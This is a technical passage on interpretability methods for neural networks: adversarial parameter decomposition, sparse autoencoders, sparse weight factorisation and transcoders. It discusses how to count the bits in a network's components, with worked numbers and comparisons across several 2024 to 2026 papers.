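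Bushnaq and colleagues saw this problem when they moved from toy networks to language models. After training with random masks alone, they could find combinations of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal made the output worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for such combinations during training.

The search uses gradient ascent to change the numbers r step by step in the direction that most increases the error, keeping each number between 0 and 1. Meanwhile, the main training adjusts the subcomponents and their importances to reduce the error. To save computation, the search keeps its values of r from one batch of text to the next and takes three steps for each step of the main training. The method still uses the random masks as well, because training can stall early without them.

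For evaluation, the search starts from scratch and must use the same r for each subcomponent across the whole batch. Sharing r steers the search towards flaws that affect many texts, rather than small interference effects that an unrestricted search could exploit on a single text.

The subcomponents never add up to the weights exactly, so the method puts the difference for each matrix into a leftover called the Delta-component:

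Δ = W − Σ_c U_c V_cᵀ

The Delta-component can have any rank, so it could easily hide part of the network's computation. To prevent this, Bushnaq and colleagues fix its importance at 0, so the random and adversarial masks can remove any amount of it on any input. An additional loss keeps its entries small.

They also replaced the tiny predictors of causal importance with one large transformer that receives activations from every layer and position. Going by the dimensions they report, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model they decomposed. A predictor this large could perhaps encode the correct output in its choice of which parts to keep, much as the lookup table does. The random and adversarial masks are the main protection against this, because they change the choice in ways the predictor doesn't control.

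### The frequency penalty

Limiting subcomponents to rank one doesn't guarantee that each contains a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues found signs of subcomponents that did two unrelated jobs, one when the input pointed along the read direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. The minimality loss doesn't favor separating the two jobs. If each job comes up on 500 inputs, one combined subcomponent is needed 1,000 times, and two separate ones are needed 500 times each, for the same total.

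The frequency penalty makes the combined subcomponent more expensive:

L_frequency = (1/N) · Σ_c Σ_x g_c(x)^p · log₂(1 + Σ_x′ g_c(x′)^p)

Here N is the number of token positions in the batch, and x and x′ both run over those positions. If the importances are all 0 or 1, a subcomponent needed n times contributes n · log₂(1 + n) / N. Before dividing by N, the combined subcomponent contributes 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,970, and the separate ones 2 × 500 × log₂ 501, or about 8,970. Splitting a subcomponent into two that are each needed half as often therefore lowers the total by about 1 per use.

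Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by the precision that the weights need. Suppose a sender rounds a subcomponent's weights to b bits, which leaves an error proportional to 2^(−b). The error does no harm on inputs that don't need the subcomponent. On each input that does, it increases the divergence from the original output by an amount proportional to the error raised to some power q. With n such inputs, keeping the total below a fixed limit requires

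b > (1/q) · log₂ n + constant

so a subcomponent that the network needs more often has to be written more precisely. If q = 2, quadrupling the number of uses adds one bit to each weight.

This supports a logarithm, but multiplying it by n counts the extra precision at every use, which assumes that the description of each input has to include the weights again. If the sender transmitted each subcomponent only once, its extra precision would count once, however often the network used it. The derivation also assumes that equal errors do equal damage in every subcomponent and on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error and aren't confident that it is the best one.

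### A decomposed language model

The language model they decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the vocabulary table. It was trained on the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use when the decomposition finished training. A token position needed 205 of these on average, or 2.1%. Listing 205 of the 9,972 by index takes about 2,700 bits.

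The layers differed a great deal in how many subcomponents they used. The second layer had only 848 in use, and an average position needed 19 of them. The last layer had 3,472 in use, and an average position needed 92.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied different masks to the model and measured how well it predicted new text. The loss in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. The last column shows how much of the original training run was needed to reach the same loss.

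| What remains in the model | Loss | Share of training run |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the Delta-component | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents with an importance above 0 give a loss of 2.94, which is 0.23 above the original, or about a third of a bit per token. Late in training, even slight improvements take a lot of computation, so this loss matches that of a model trained with only about an eighth of the original's training compute. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a figure of 10% for replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse dictionary of 16 million features, though the two models may not be comparable on this measure.

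Random masks, which leave the unneeded subcomponents in at random strengths, give a lower loss than keeping only the needed ones, so the unneeded ones must do something useful. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor treats importance as nearly all or nothing, although it is a matter of degree. They suggest predicting a range of cut-offs instead, which would give descriptions from short and rough to long and accurate, with 205 as one point on that scale.

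### How much removal the model tolerates

The adversarial search does much more damage than random masks, and the damage grows quickly with the number of steps. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67.2, as Bushnaq and colleagues note in the web version of the paper. Removing only parts that the method had marked as unneeded could therefore do about 60% as much damage as deleting all the matrices.

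This is a serious weakness for any attempt to assign bits to a mechanism, because the number of bits depends on how often the network needs each part, and these results show that "unneeded" parts are only approximately unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the robustness too low and expect better search methods to raise it. They don't want complete robustness, because even a good decomposition could fail against a search that was free to exploit all the interference. They have no firm answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest considering which removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model, and requiring those to be safe.

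Adversarial training helped, as a control run without it had higher losses, especially when the masks removed nearly all of the unneeded parts. Adversarial masks also mattered when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts responsible for particular predictions. For closing a bracket, a search without adversarial masks returned only 14 subcomponents, which failed completely when tested with adversarial masks. In their post about the paper, they say this casts some doubt on the faithfulness of subnetworks found by other methods.

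Repeated runs on the same model didn't agree closely. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each subcomponent from one run with the most similar one from another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.13 before training. For whole rank-one matrices, it was 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. In that case, a mechanism's description length could depend on which run's decomposition is used, unless all the runs gave the same total for the subcomponents involved.

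### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative for studying the same computations is the transcoder, which replaces one of the model's MLP layers (a pair of weight matrices with a simple function between them) with a much wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time. Per-layer transcoders imitate one layer each. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

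Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured how much the loss increased. For a given number of active parts, the loss increased less with adversarial decomposition than with either kind of transcoder. This was true whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per layer output or active parameters. But the comparison favoured their method, because it was trained to reproduce the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's output.

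They then trained the transcoders on the final output as well, and the advantage disappeared. Per-layer transcoders with 16 active features raised the loss by about 0.23 when tested the way they were trained, compared with about 0.42 for adversarial decomposition.

The transcoders' results depended heavily on the test, though. Some transcoders were trained on clean inputs, meaning the activations that the original model would produce at each layer, and others on inputs that included the errors of earlier transcoders. The loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5 when Bushnaq and colleagues gave the first group inputs with errors, and by 1.6 to 2.2 when they gave the second group clean inputs. With adversarial decomposition, the loss rose by about 0.32 to 0.42 with either kind of input, and when they replaced a single layer.

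A transcoder that works only when its inputs contain earlier transcoders' errors has learned to compensate for those errors, which the original model does not need to do. It can therefore give a more accurate description with fewer active parts while describing a different computation from the original model's. Subcomponents have less freedom to do this because any selection of them is still a set of weights for the original architecture.

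Bushnaq and colleagues also compared small and large versions of each method to examine feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. In a small per-layer transcoder, 57% of the features had more than one close match in a version with eight times as many features. For adversarial decomposition, the figure was 2.7%. However, subcomponents from different runs rarely match closely at all, which may explain some of the difference.

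### Larger models and narrower targets

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) later tested adversarial decomposition on larger models in *Weights Read and Write Features*, with poor results. They decomposed one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To measure interpretability, they gave a language model four text examples on which a subcomponent was active and one from another subcomponent, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. Adversarial decomposition scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, 0.20 on Gemma and 0.22 on Qwen.

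The editing results were also poor. Cao and colleagues removed the subcomponents that seemed most responsible for a chosen feature and measured how far the effect was confined to that feature. On Qwen, this did 0.9 times as well as removing subcomponents at random. Their own method, which ties each subcomponent to a feature in the model's activations, scored 0.57 for interpretability on Qwen and did 6.7 times as well as random removal at editing.

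They compared a rival method with their own on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed a whole model. Their method also omits the losses that make subcomponents add up to the weights and remain removable in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Their subcomponents may be easier to interpret and edit, but their training doesn't require the property that rules out lookup tables. Still, the near-chance scores are a reason not to assume that the results for a four-layer model will carry over to models of practical size.

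Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, choose some target inputs and split into subcomponents only the mechanisms that the model uses on them. The rest of each matrix stays in a catch-all component. The adversarial search can remove any amount of this component on target inputs, but the component always stays in place on other text so that the subcomponents don't have to account for unrelated behaviour.

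A decomposition of the same four-layer model that targeted only web-page styling code (CSS) took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. It produced 1,638 subcomponents, of which an average position needed about 90, and its reported accuracy was at least as good as that of the full version. A model made of these subcomponents alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other kind of text.

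They also studied a 12-layer model, targeting two lines of Python. Programmers almost always shorten the library "numpy" to "np" and "pandas" to "pd", and the model had memorised both. Removing a few subcomponents erased either abbreviation with hardly any effect on other text. Swapping the write directions of two pairs of subcomponents made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". This is strong evidence that the method had found the right parts, since its training doesn't reward successful swaps.

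For comparison, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the same model using only the two target lines and no catch-all component. The subcomponents reproduced the right completions, but removing any of them seriously disrupted the model on other text. Christensen and Smith's decomposition of GPT-2 small also relied on a narrow set of inputs, although they checked their edits on a wider set of facts.

Targeting could make it practical to study a goal in a model too large to decompose in full, if researchers knew which inputs activated the goal. But the subcomponents it finds describe only what the model uses on the target inputs, and Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that they aren't identical to those from a full decomposition. The number of bits needed to describe a goal would then depend on the inputs chosen to reveal it.

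## Description length applied to sparse dictionaries of activations

Researchers have also worked out a bit count for an approach more widely used than parameter decomposition, which divides a network's activations rather than its weights. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a sparse dictionary. This is a large set of directions in the space of activations, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any one activation.

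A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation x, which is a list of d numbers, and computes a strength for each of the D directions in the dictionary. D is usually much larger than d. In a common version, the encoder keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then computes

x̂ = b + Σ z_i · v_i

where z_i is the strength of direction i, v_i is the direction itself and b is a fixed offset. Training adjusts both halves to reduce the squared difference between x and x̂. On a sentence about a football match in Rome, for example, the nonzero strengths might belong to directions for sport, Italy and the past tense.

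### A code for activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat the autoencoder as a two-part code. A sender transmits the decoder once and then the nonzero strengths for each activation, from which the receiver rebuilds the activation. If L₀ strengths are nonzero, sending them takes at most about

L₀ · (B + log₂ D)

bits, where B is the number of bits per strength. The formula is the same as for rank-one components in attribution-based decomposition. The reconstruction error takes no bits here. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead set a tolerance for the error and compare only dictionaries that stay within it.

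Description length depends on the choice of dictionary. Suppose a sender has to transmit 4,096 different activations of a layer with 16 neurons, with every number rounded to 4 bits. A dense code sends all 16 numbers for each activation. A sparse code uses a dictionary of 32 directions and rebuilds each activation from two of them. A one-hot code uses a dictionary that lists all 4,096 activations, so the sender only transmits a position in the list.

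| Code | Bits per activation | Bits for the dictionary | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 16 × 4 = 64 | 0 | 262,144 |
| Sparse | 2 × (4 + 5) = 18 | 2,048 | 75,776 |
| One-hot | 12 | 262,144 | 311,296 |

The one-hot code has the shortest messages but the longest total. If the dictionary were free, it would beat the sparse code.

Ayonrinde and colleagues made a similar comparison for one layer of GPT-2 small, using an open-source dictionary of 25,000 directions, of which 65 are active on an average token. Identifying the active directions and sending their strengths at 7 bits each takes 1,405 bits per token, whereas sending the layer's 768 numbers at 7 bits each takes 5,376. For the one-hot code, they assumed a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens and calculated 13,993 bits. Their formula gives 2,006, which is 1,999 bits for the position and 7 for the strength.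 In the comments on an earlier forum version of *Interpretability as Compression*, they explain that they multiplied the 1,999 by 7 and point out that even 1,999 is more than 1,405.

However, a one-hot dictionary only has to list the activations that occur in the dataset. For a billion tokens, specifying a position in the list takes 30 bits, far fewer than the sparse code needs. Message length alone therefore can't exclude this dictionary, just as it can't exclude the lookup table that random masks rule out. Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary would exclude it, and so would testing it on new text.

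The comparison with the dense code also favors the sparse code, which loses 7% of the variance in the activations while the dense code is treated as exact. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this slightly unfair. One more bit of precision halves the error in a number and so divides the error's variance by four. A dense code allowed the same 7% loss would therefore need about ½ · log₂(1/0.07), or 1.9 bits per number, if the numbers are independent and normally distributed. That comes to roughly 1,500 bits for all 768 numbers, close to the sparse code's 1,405. Either code could be improved, so this rough estimate doesn't settle which is shorter, but most of the apparent saving comes from allowing the sparse code this error.

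### Choosing the size of the dictionary

The main experiment in *Interpretability as Compression* used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with different numbers of directions and levels of sparsity, all with a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. They rounded the strengths as coarsely as they could without noticeably changing the error, which left about 5 bits per nonzero strength. They then computed the entropy of each direction's rounded strength, which is the average number of bits needed to send it under the best code for that direction. The best dictionary was the one with the smallest sum of entropies.

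Small dictionaries needed many active directions per image, so most of the bits encoded the directions' strengths, and the directions looked like dots or small fragments of digits. Very large dictionaries needed few active directions, but specifying which ones were active took many bits, and the directions looked like whole digits copied from the dataset. Dictionaries of intermediate size gave the shortest descriptions, and their directions looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Minimising only the number of active directions would have favoured the whole digits.

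These totals leave out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues include it in their definition of description length but drop it because the sender transmits it only once and its share per activation shrinks as the dataset grows. The GPT-2 dictionary has 19.2 million numbers, which take about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. That is 1,536 bits per token over 100,000 tokens, more than the strengths take, but only 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens.

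Counting the dictionary would make the optimal dictionary smaller, especially with little data. Each new direction for the GPT-2 layer adds 6,144 bits, so one that saves 10 bits each time it is active must be active at least 615 times to be worth including. With enough data, the optimal size approaches the one found without counting the dictionary, as long as the dictionary doesn't grow with the dataset. But only the dictionary describes the directions, so a measurement of a goal's description length that leaves it out omits any bits needed to specify a direction that represents the goal.

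Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* had earlier proposed counting the information in both the strengths and the dictionary, estimated from histograms of their entries. It tested this on artificial data with a known number of features, made by projecting sparse vectors into 32 dimensions. The best trade-off between error and total information came when the dictionary had exactly as many directions as there were features. It presented this result as preliminary and said that finding the same pattern in real data would be significant evidence that real features exist. The MNIST experiment found a similar minimum in real images, though without counting the dictionary.

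Another option is to penalise each direction during training. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalises the sum of each direction's largest strength anywhere in the dataset. A direction adds nothing to the sum only if it is never active. The paper interprets the sum as the code length for introducing directions, alongside code lengths for the strengths and the error. But a direction that takes 100 bits to write down adds as much to the sum as one that takes 10,000 if their largest strengths are equal, so the sum is a proxy for a bit count, much as the Schatten norm is a proxy for rank.

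### Feature splitting

Feature splitting is common in large dictionaries. Only some of the narrower features mark useful distinctions. Ayonrinde and colleagues mention a dictionary with dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

They use a toy model to show when splitting shortens the description. Each input can have property A, property B, both or neither. One dictionary has a direction for each property and activates both directions when an input has both properties. The other has three directions, for A alone, B alone and the two together, so it never activates more than one. The second dictionary has fewer active directions on average, but it doesn't always take fewer bits. If each property is present on 10% of inputs, the average bits per input are as follows:

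| | Both present on 1% of inputs | Both present on 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Two directions | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Three directions | 0.954 | 0.685 |

When the properties are independent (the 1% column), splitting makes the description longer. When they usually occur together, it makes it shorter.

This result depends on encoding each direction separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases, so a code that used the relationships between directions would need the same number of bits for both (0.938 in the first column and 0.680 in the second). Ayonrinde and colleagues require separate encoding so that people can understand each direction without considering the others, a condition they call independent additivity. The rule against needless splitting therefore comes from this condition as much as from description length.

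They relax the condition for features that form a hierarchy. Every bird is an animal, so the sender can first say whether an animal is present and, if so, whether it is a bird. If animals appear on 10% of inputs and half of them are birds, this takes an average of 0.569 bits per input, compared with 0.573 for separate "bird" and "other animal" directions. The bits for "bird" are a conditional description length, since the receiver already knows whether an animal is present.

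Short codes can also merge concepts that people would keep apart. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study a simplified setting in which concepts are perpendicular directions that are either present or absent. If two concepts often occur together, a single direction for the pair removes twice as much error as a direction for either one, but still counts as one active direction. They prove that if the best dictionary of a given sparsity mixes concepts, a dictionary with one concept per direction must have either more active directions or more error. How much more depends on how often the concepts occur together in the data. The merge rule for weight components also joins things that people would keep apart, such as the steering wheel and the speedometer.

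Newer evidence suggests that splitting is less severe than many researchers thought. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 directions on two models that turn texts into vectors. In dictionaries with roughly 4,000 directions, about 70% of the directions had a match in all five larger sizes. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and returned when it grew further. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

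Peng and colleagues explain this with a theory in which every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and larger dictionaries recover more of that set, starting with the most common features. Under their assumptions, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly needs at least twice as many active features on some input. They call the maximum number of active features the "description length", though it is not measured in bits. The theory still requires features to sometimes occur apart, because no dictionary can separate two features that are always present together.

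### What these bits describe

The code treats each direction separately, so each has its own number of bits. That number depends on the distribution of the direction's strength, not on how the network computes it. Suppose one direction marks mentions of a bridge and another marks errors in reasoning, and each is either on or off and is on for 1% of tokens. Each takes 0.08 bits per token, although detecting an error in reasoning probably requires far more of the network's weights.

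The description length also depends on the text. If a direction for chess is active on one token in 10,000, it takes about 0.0015 bits per token. On a collection of texts about chess, where it might be active half the time, it takes 1 bit per token, even though the network's weights are the same. A direction with the same strength on every input takes no bits, because the decoder's fixed offset can supply it. If a network represented its goal this way, the goal would take zero bits, however complicated it was.

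The MNIST experiment is an extreme case because the autoencoders compressed the images themselves, so the pen strokes and their bit counts described handwriting rather than the computation of another network. A layer that received such images could have stroke-like patterns in its activations even if none of the later weights responded to strokes. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that studying activations alone is likely to find features that explain the activations' statistics rather than the features that the model's computations use.

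*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves that two equally sparse codes can have the same squared error but preserve different signals, so the bits and the error together do not determine which information survives. On GPT-2 small, Deshpande added a training loss that protects what simple linear predictors can read from the activations. This reduced the distortion of those predictions by about 11%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. A sparse code could therefore lose a faint signal that affects what a network pursues and still stay within the permitted error.

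Sparse autoencoders have also had mixed results in practice. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review tests on 113 tasks of detecting known concepts in text, where classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's strengths did no better than ones that used the original activations. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than sparse autoencoders for making a model discuss a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders after results like these. *Position* argues that the dictionaries are still valuable for finding concepts nobody specified in advance, such as the properties of headlines that predict how many readers click. That use needs only a good description of the data, but assigning bits to a mechanism requires a description of the computation.

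### Sparsity in the weights

Some researchers have therefore moved from activations to computation. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms, Ayonrinde and colleagues, 2026) applies minimum description length to explanations that must be faithful to the original computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead trained language models in which most weights are zero. The circuits in these models were easier to understand, but the method was hard to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

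Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start with an ordinary trained network and approximate a weight matrix W by a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit, which is like a subcomponent except that its read and write directions have many zeros. The researcher sets the total number of nonzero entries, K, and the method searches for the factors that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of activations. Finding the exact optimum is infeasible, so the method improves one factor at a time while holding the other fixed.

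The standard version has no more units than the smaller dimension of W, so it couldn't separate five mechanisms in a matrix with two rows, something stochastic decomposition did in the toy network.

Yan and colleagues rank units by a gradient-based attribution to find those responsible for a task. They then replace the activations of all but the top units with their averages to test whether the top units are sufficient for the task, and replace only those of the top units to test whether they are necessary. The size of the circuit is the number of units it contains or the number of nonzero weights in them.

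Replacing one GPT-2 small matrix with factors that had half as many nonzero entries raised the model's loss by only 0.0009, after fitting on 16,384 tokens. Transcoders needed about two million tokens to reach similar accuracy. Across four tasks, including choosing the right pronoun, the new method's circuits had substantially fewer nonzero weights than the alternatives' circuits, partly because only the new method limits the number of nonzero weights. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the model, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the nonzero values reduced it to 3.44, about the same as for a model trained to be sparse from the start on 140 times as many tokens.

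Yan and colleagues also tried fitting the factors to the weights alone, without activations. With a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, these factors approximated the weights better than the standard version did, with a relative error of 0.366 rather than 0.415. But they did more damage to the model's predictions on typical text.

Yan and colleagues count units and nonzero weights rather than bits, but these counts can be roughly converted to bits. At 8 bits per number, the original GPT-2 matrix takes 18.9 million bits. Factors with half as many nonzero entries take 9.4 million bits for the values and about 2.8 million for their positions. The total is about 12.2 million bits, or some 16,000 per unit on average. This figure measures weights, so unlike the entropy of a direction's strength, it doesn't depend on how often the network uses the unit.

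The figure would still be hard to treat as the description length of a mechanism. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the factors aren't unique and can change with the sample of activations, the starting point and the choice of K. The method also doesn't require every combination of unneeded units to be removable, and Yan and colleagues found that some units interact when their outputs pass through the network's nonlinear functions. A unit's bits could therefore describe part of a mechanism or parts of several.

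## What a component's bits measure

"The number of bits in a component" can mean at least three things. The naming length is the number of bits needed to say that the component is active on a given input. The storage length is the number needed to write down the component's weights once. The computation length is the number needed to write down what those weights do, for instance as a program.

The number of bits needed to name the components behind a computation can be very different from the number needed to store them or to write the computation as a program. Given the words "The princess lost", the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Under the simplest test, six subcomponents are enough to reproduce this prediction. Naming these six out of the 9,972 in use takes 80 bits. Four are in MLP matrices and two are in attention matrices,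 and together they contain 18,432 numbers, which take about 147,000 bits to store at 8 bits each. A program for the same computation might need only one line, such as "after a female subject and a verb, predict 'her'", if the programming language already had the concepts of a female subject and a verb.

The formula for attribution-based decomposition counts the bits needed to name components, plus a term for rank. Braun and colleagues assume a receiver who already has all the weights, so the formula doesn't count the bits needed to store them. The argument that training favours simple goals needs either that storage quantity, which is close to Carlsmith's parameter simplicity, or the computation length, which Hubinger measures as the length of the rewritten code.

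### Naming costs

The number of bits needed to name a component doesn't depend on what the component contains. With 9,972 subcomponents to choose from, each name takes 13.3 bits. A better code can make some names much shorter. For example, one key subcomponent in the second layer is active on 99.8% of tokens. Listing it by name takes 13.3 bits on nearly every token, but a code based on its frequency needs only about 0.02 bits per token to record whether it is active. Under the best code, the number of bits used to name a component measures how hard it is to predict when the network will use that component.

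Someone who has all the weights can reproduce the network's behaviour by running it, without the names. The names are for a reader who wants to know which parts matter on an input. Cao and colleagues make this information part of the component, which they define by its read direction, its write direction and the function that determines its importance at each token. By that definition, the weights alone are an incomplete description. In the decomposition of the four-layer model, the importance function is a separate network of about 540 million parameters, or about 54,000 for each subcomponent in use. The largest subcomponents have only 3,840 numbers of their own.

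### Storage costs

A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of a matrix, so describing it takes one number for each row and one for each column. For an MLP matrix of 768 by 3,072, that is 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.36 million for the whole matrix. Describing 614 subcomponents therefore takes roughly as many numbers as describing the matrix. For an attention matrix of 768 by 768, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers, and 384 subcomponents take as many as the matrix.

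Both break-even points are below 768, the highest rank that either matrix can have. A decomposition into 768 subcomponents therefore takes more numbers than the matrix itself. Separating mechanisms in superposition requires even more subcomponents, which lengthens the description further unless the subcomponents share directions that the sender can write just once.

The model's 24 matrices contain 28.3 million numbers. The 9,972 subcomponents would take 15.3 million numbers if they were all in attention matrices, and 38.3 million if they were all in MLP matrices. Other details in the paper narrow this range. In the second layer, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 subcomponents in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix, 226 in the value matrix and 97 in the output matrix. The other 462 are in the MLP. They also allowed at most 3,072 subcomponents in the attention matrices of any one layer, so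 some of the subcomponents in the first and last layers must be in the MLP.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Numbers in the subcomponents (millions) | Numbers in the original matrices (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 7.2 to 14.2 | 7.1 |
| Second | 848 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
| Third | 1,943 | 3.0 to 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 6.3 to 13.3 | 7.1 |
| All | 9,972 | 18.8 to 37.4 | 28.3 |

The second layer shrinks to a third of its original size, while the first layer grows, however its subcomponents are divided between attention and MLP. If every layer had the same mix as the second, the total would be 27.8 million numbers, almost the same as for the original weights. Decomposition probably doesn't make the whole network much shorter to write down, but it does shorten the description of what the network uses on a single input. An average token position needs 205 subcomponents, which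 take between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, or 1% to 3% of the original weights.

These totals leave out the Delta-component, so they apply to a close approximation of the weights. They also depend on which subcomponents count as in use. The figure of 9,972 includes every subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million. In another experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues counted subcomponents that were active at least once per million tokens and found about 6,500 to 7,000. That number hardly changed when they started the method with half, twice or four times as many subcomponents. This suggests that the number of bits needed for storage doesn't simply reflect how many subcomponents the researcher allowed.

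Converting numbers to bits requires choosing a precision, and by the argument behind the frequency penalty, subcomponents that the network uses more often need a higher one. KL divergence is at its minimum when two sets of predictions match exactly, so it grows roughly with the square of a small error, and four times as many uses therefore add one bit per number. In the second layer, the key subcomponent that is active on 99.8% of tokens has the same shape as one for punctuation and line breaks that is active on 16%. To keep the damage equal, the more active one needs about 1.3 extra bits per number, or 2,000 bits in total. Even the number of bits needed to store a subcomponent therefore depends on the text. A goal that affected every token would take more bits to store than a rarely used fact with the same number of weights.

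### Computation length

Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of how the network turns an input into an output, but they acknowledge that they don't measure the length of this computation. They call the length of the parameters used along the way "merely a proxy measure" for it. They say that their rank limit and frequency penalty are one possible set of proxies, and that there is no reason to think these are the best. They add that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

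An example from Bushnaq and colleagues shows how rank can fail as a proxy. In "ping-pong superposition", 64 rank-one circuits fit into layers of 21 neurons, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share neurons, and the matrices in each group sum to another rank-one matrix. Specifying that matrix takes 42 numbers whether it contains one circuit or eight. The frequency penalty favors separating the eight circuits during training, but the researchers expect that rank may fail in other ways they haven't identified.

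The proxy can also be far too high. A program that does the same computation as a 768-by-768 identity matrix only has to return its input. But the matrix has full rank, so a decomposition needs at least 768 subcomponents, which together contain 1.18 million numbers.

Some computations also depend on how subcomponents fit together. The second layer has a query subcomponent that responds to nearly all linking verbs, such as "is" and "seems", but it is mostly important only when "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is". This is because a query can affect attention only if an earlier token supplies a matching key, and two key subcomponents respond to those words. The rule "look back from a linking verb to 'it' or 'there'" comes from the match between the write directions of the query and the keys, so none of the three subcomponents contains it alone.

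Bushnaq and colleagues trace such interactions with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each subcomponent influenced the others on a particular input. These graphs don't include the functions that connect the subcomponents, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. A full description of the computation would have to include those functions.

The interactions between subcomponents may be manageable. In a preliminary test on the MLP layers, Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how strongly pairs of subcomponents interact at the same neurons. Most pairs in the first layer interacted weakly, and many of the strong interactions were within a group of related subcomponents or involved a few that interact with almost all the others. If this held more generally, the computation length of a mechanism might be close to the combined length of its parts and a short list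 of connections. But the estimate is crude, and it doesn't measure how much the interactions affect the output.

### Grouping subcomponents into components

A mechanism may consist of several subcomponents, so its cost depends on which ones belong to it. In their 2025 paper on toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues had no formal procedure for this because the groups were easy to identify. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues choose the groups that minimise

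L = Σ_i s_i · (log₂ k + α · r_i)

where k is the number of groups, s_i is the number of token positions on which group i is active, and r_i is its rank, or roughly the number of subcomponents in it. A group is active if any of its members has a causal importance above 0.01.

This is the merge rule from attribution-based decomposition, but with a different justification for α. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine two receivers. One receives descriptions of a whole dataset and already has the components, so the sender only names the active ones, at log₂ k bits each. The other receives the description of a single input and has no components, so the sender must include the weights of every active component. The length of those weights is proportional to the component's rank, and α sets how much this second message counts relative to the first.

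The new justification answers Semendinger's objection that a component of rank two shouldn't need two attributions, since such a component does need twice as many weights as one of rank one. But the sum no longer equals the length of any single message. At 8 bits per number, a subcomponent takes 30,720 bits in an MLP matrix and 12,288 in an attention matrix, while the formula assigns α to both. The formula also omits the bits needed to write the components down once for the whole dataset, which are the relevant bits for an argument about how many parameters a goal takes up.

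As before, a larger α makes merging harder. For two equally common subcomponents, merging shortens the description when

α < p / (1 − p) · (log₂ k) / 2

where p is the fraction of one subcomponent's uses on which the other is also active. With 9,972 groups, setting α to 1 merges subcomponents that coincide on more than 13% of their uses. Setting it to 8 raises the threshold to 55%, and setting it to 30,720, the literal number of bits in an MLP subcomponent, raises it to 99.98%. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they didn't tune α carefully.

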